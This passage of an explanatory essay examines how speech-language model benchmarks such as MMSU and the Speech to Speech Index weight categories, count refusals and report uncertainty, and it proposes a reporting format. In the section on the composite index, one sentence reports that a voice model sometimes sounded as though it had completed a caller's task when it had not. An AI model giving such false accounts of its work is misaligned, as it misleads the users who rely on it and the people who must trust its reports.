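Gemini 3.1 Pro's total score is 19.2 points higher than GPT-audio-1.5's. By the formula above, perceiving paralinguistic information accounts for 10.2 of those points and reasoning about sound patterns for 4.2. GPT-audio-1.5 scores slightly higher on reasoning about meaning, so someone who only needs answers to spoken questions might lose little by choosing it, despite its lower total.

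But a category score is an average across tasks. Gemini-1.5-Pro leads on perceiving sound patterns by 152 questions. None of the nine tasks in that group has more than about 120 questions, so the lead must come from at least two tasks, and the group score does not show which. When Wang and colleagues compared six models task by task, Kimi-Audio did best at perceiving stress, one of the nine tasks, although Gemini led the group as a whole.

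Paralinguistic reasoning also combines different skills. Of its 335 questions, 109 ask whether a voice is human or synthetic. A model that can't recognise synthetic speech could therefore lose about a third of the marks, however well it understands an upset caller.

Even a single task can combine several abilities. In MMSU's volume task, a model hears one speaker at different volumes and must choose the correct order of loud, medium and quiet. Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, object that such tasks require comparing and ordering segments as well as hearing them. In their own test, the model hears a short clip in which one property, such as pitch, volume or background noise, rises or falls, and it answers "increase" or "decrease". People averaged 94.4% accuracy. All five models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, Kimi-Audio, averaged 51.8%.

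Ordering is therefore not the main obstacle, at least for these models. Words are not the only obstacle either, since the highest score was only 64.2% when Ryu and Yanaka replaced the speech with pure tones for four of the nine properties. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers could detect changes in volume and noise up to the last layers, where the models failed to use them, while information about other properties faded before the last layers. The two faults need different repairs, but both produce the same low perception score.

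### Weights

Paralinguistic questions make up 26.9% of MMSU, a weight that nobody derived from how people use voice assistants. Each of the benchmark's 47 tasks has roughly a hundred questions, so a category's weight mostly reflects how many tasks the designers came up with for it.

To see what a different weight would do, combine each model's two paralinguistic scores into one:

$$P = \frac{1010\,p_{\text{perception}} + 335\,p_{\text{reasoning}}}{1345}$$

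$O$ combines the four other groups in the same way, over 3,655 questions. For a paralinguistic weight $w$, the total is $wP + (1-w)O$. For Gemini-1.5-Pro, $P$ is 35.0 and $O$ is 70.0, so a weight of one half gives a total of 52.5.

| | Paralinguistic ($P$) | Everything else ($O$) | Total at 26.9% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 35.0 | 70.0 | 60.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 41.6 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 54.6 |
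| Kimi-Audio | 40.6 | 66.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |

At a weight of 26.9%, the totals match the published ones to within a tenth of a point, and Gemini ranks first. Qwen overtakes Gemini at 27 or 28%, and Kimi-Audio does so at about 41%. At 50%, Gemini ranks last.

Even when paralinguistic tasks make up half the total, the ranking depends on how perception and reasoning are weighted within that half. Three quarters of the paralinguistic questions test perception. If perception and reasoning counted equally, Kimi-Audio would come first with 55.8, ahead of Qwen's 55.7. Each of the three models therefore comes first under one defensible set of weights, but the margins are small, and I would not draw strong conclusions from any of the three rankings.

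A model that scores higher than another in every group also has the higher overall score, however the groups are weighted. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than Gemini-1.5-Pro in all six groups.

### Refusals

GPT-4o-Audio scored 21.44% on perceiving paralinguistic information, which is below chance. Random guessing would rarely produce a score that low on 1,010 questions. The refusals mentioned earlier are a likely cause.

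We can roughly estimate how much refusals could have lowered the model's score in this category. Wang and colleagues examined 300 of the model's errors from the whole benchmark and classed 14.7% as refusals. The model got about 2,180 questions wrong, which suggests about 320 refusals. If all of them fell in this category, the model's 217 correct answers would be 31% of the 690 questions it answered, or between 28% and 37% allowing for the small sample of errors.

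Refusals can therefore explain why the score is below chance, but allowing for them does not make it a good score. Even on this generous assumption, the model did about as well as Gemini-1.5-Pro and worse than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

GPT-audio-1.5's 29.11% in the same category is ambiguous for the same reason. Evaluators should report the share of questions a model answers, $c$, and its accuracy on those, $a$. The usual score is the product $c \times a$, which measures how often a user gets a correct answer. Accuracy on answered questions, $a$, is closer to a measure of hearing, though an imperfect one because a model may decline questions that are hard for it. Some buyers will prefer a model that refuses to identify people by voice.

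How evaluators count refusals can change a score considerably. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, describes a change to its scoring rule in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. Until March 2026, it excluded unanswered questions when calculating accuracy on its test of spoken puzzles, and since then it has counted them as wrong. A model that got 810 of 1,000 questions right and left 100 unanswered would have scored 90% under the old rule and 81% under the new one.

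### Other differences that come from the test

The same model can get different scores from different evaluators. *Audio-DeepThinker* reports that Qwen3-Omni-Thinking scores 71.40% on MMSU's perception questions and 82.73% on its reasoning questions. *Escape the Language Prior* (2026) reports 74.19% and 78.55%. The gap between perception and reasoning is 11.3 points in the first paper and 4.4 in the second, although the model and the questions are nominally the same. A difference of three or four points between models is therefore weak evidence when their scores come from different papers. The gaps of 12 and 15 points between Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct are stronger evidence.

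Some disagreements are probably errors in tables. *Beyond Transcription* (2026) puts Kimi-Audio ahead of Qwen2.5-Omni on MMSU, 59.8% to 58.1%, which reverses the original order. But the paper also gives Qwen 42.7% on perception and 77.6% on reasoning, which imply a total of 59.6%. Wang and colleagues' own results give Gemini-2.0-Flash 40.83% on perception, 47.83% on reasoning and 51.03% overall, but an average cannot be higher than both of its parts. The model's scores on the three groups of reasoning questions imply about 65.9% for reasoning, and both *Audio-DeepThinker* and *AudioRSI* repeat the wrong figure. Readers can catch such mistakes only when a paper publishes the component scores and the number of questions behind each.

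Some models may also benefit from having trained on the recordings used in a test. About 77% of MMSU's audio comes from public collections such as RAVDESS, in which actors speak with set emotions. For stress, intonation, pauses and drawn-out sounds, Wang and colleagues hired voice actors to make new recordings. A model trained on the public collections could therefore score higher on emotion than on stress even if it recognises both equally well. Wang and colleagues suggest that models predict gender well because their training included similar tasks.

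Experiments that keep the test fixed and change only the model give better evidence. *Beyond Transcription* trained a model on structured descriptions of recordings, covering the words, the speaker and the surroundings, and on questions about them. Without this material, the model's MMSU perception score dropped by 15.0 points, while its reasoning score stayed stable. This difference clearly came from the model, but it may reflect practice at answering such questions as well as better perception of the audio.

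### Difficulty, human ceilings and small samples

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 88.00% on reasoning about meaning and 37.33% on perceiving sound patterns. The students scored higher on perceiving sound patterns (94.32%) than on reasoning about meaning (82.16%). The model is therefore better at reasoning about meaning than at perceiving sound patterns, which its own scores could not establish because one set of questions might have been easier.

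A score can also be placed on the scale from guessing to human performance:

$$\frac{\text{model} - \text{chance}}{\text{human} - \text{chance}}$$

On perceiving sound patterns, Qwen covered 18% of the distance from chance to human accuracy, and Gemini-1.5-Pro covered 41%. On reasoning about meaning, Qwen reached 110% and Gemini 95%. This scale matters because human accuracy varies between tasks. Ryu and Yanaka's listeners were right about changes in pitch 84.7% of the time and about changes in volume 100% of the time. An accuracy of 80% would therefore be 86% of the way from chance to human performance for pitch, but only 60% of the way for volume.

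Difficulty also affects comparisons between models, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to differ. Gemini leads by 16.3 points on sound patterns and Qwen by 8.5 on reasoning about meaning, but in both cases the leader's odds (the number of right answers for every wrong one) are about 1.9 times its rival's.

Finer categories give less certain scores. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions right, the Wilson interval, which behaves well in small samples, is

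$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. A score of 50% on a hundred questions, the size of a typical MMSU task, has an interval from 40% to 60%. *Listen-to-Reason* (2026) breaks the audio benchmark MMAU down into categories as small as ten questions. In one of these, on song lyrics, two systems each scored 90%, with an interval from 60% to 98%. The score without any audio was 60%.

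Comparing models on many scores also makes it more likely that some differences will appear by chance. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a benchmark with more than 60 metrics, including measures of tone, emotion and speaker identity. If two equally good models are compared on 60 independent metrics, about three differences will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the few categories that matter before they look at the results.

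### A composite in current use

The Speech to Speech Index from Artificial Analysis compresses everything into one number for models that both hear and speak. It is the plain average of four components:

- accuracy on 1,000 spoken logic puzzles, called Big Bench Audio
- the share of simulated customer-service calls that the model resolves correctly, from a benchmark called τ-Voice
- the preferences of people who talk to two hidden models and pick one
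- the share of those live conversations in which the model takes the right final action, such as booking the right appointment

In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* ranked Phonic 1.1 first (90.1), followed by Phonic 1 (88.9), Grok Voice 3.0 (85.5), Gemini 4 Live (84.7) and the stronger version of GPT-Live-1 (83.3).

None of the four components separately measures how well a model understands the voice. The puzzles are read by synthetic voices and have the same answers in writing. People's preferences may depend partly on whether a model picks up their tone, but also depend on other things. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) found that preferred models tended to answer quickly and sound natural. The score of 90.1 is therefore of very little use to someone who needs a model to notice distress.

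The index also shows how much the choice of components matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched it in June with three components, including one for turn-taking, pauses and interruptions. In August the company replaced that component with the two from live conversations.

| | GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | Grok Voice 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken puzzles | 96.6 | 97.1 |
| Simulated calls | 39.8 | 52.1 |
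| Turn-taking (June only) | 95.3 | 77.8 |
| Preference rating (since August) | 920 | 903 |
| Live task success (since August) | 89.8 | 80.7 |
| Index in June | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Index in November | 73.6 | 73.7 |

GPT-Realtime-2 went from leading by 1.5 points to trailing by 0.1, while neither model's scores on the puzzles or the simulated calls changed.

Equal weights do not mean equal influence. The two models differ by half a point on the puzzles, which moves the index by 0.1, and by 12.3 on the simulated calls, which moves it by 3.1. Most leading models now score above 95% on the puzzles, so that component does little to separate them. The preference component has a hidden weight as well. The company converts a rating $E$ into a score with

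$$\frac{100}{1 + 10^{(800 - E)/400}}$$

With a baseline of 800, ratings of 1,000 and 1,100 become 76.0 and 84.9, a difference of 8.9 points. If the baseline were 1,000, the difference would be 14.0 points.

The average can also hide the difference between how much callers like a model and how often it completes their tasks, and a buyer needs to know both. In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* in August, callers liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best in its fastest setting, but it completed 74.6% of their tasks (interval 69.4% to 79.2%), while the highest completion rate was 94.7%. In some conversations, the model sounded as though it had done what the caller asked when it had not.

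The company publishes the components, so readers can check the index. In November, the listed components for GPT-Realtime-1.5, whose rating is fixed at 1,000, average 70.3, which matches the published index. In December, they average 71.0, but the published index is 68.8, probably because the index now uses a second version of τ-Voice while the table still shows results from the first. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable.

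### A minimum reporting format

A report on a speech-language model should name the exact versions of the model and the test, the date, the prompt and the settings. For each category, it should give the lines in the table below. The example in the table uses MMSU's questions on perceiving paralinguistic information, with the refusals estimated as above.

| | GPT-4o-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|
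| Questions | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Correct, with refusals counted as wrong | 21.4% | 39.4% |
| 95% interval | 19.0–24.1% | 36.4–42.4% |
| Refused | At most about 32% | None found in 300 errors |
| Correct among questions answered | At most about 31% | About 39% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Human score | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Correct from the written question alone | Not given | Not given |
| Correct from the question and a transcript | Not given | Not given |

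The two empty lines matter most for the claim that a model uses the voice. Filling them in takes little work, because it only requires asking the model the same questions again without the recordings.

If the report also gives a total, it should state the weights and show whether the order of the models survives a different set. Evaluators should publish each model's answer to every question too, because this allows a sharper comparison. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, and one is right on 115 of these and the other on 85. Only the disagreements carry information about which is better, so the test statistic is

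$$\frac{115 - 85}{\sqrt{115 + 85}} \approx 2.1$$

which is just enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the report had given only the two scores, say 60% and 57%, the same difference would be about 1.4 standard errors, and a reader would have to call it a tie.
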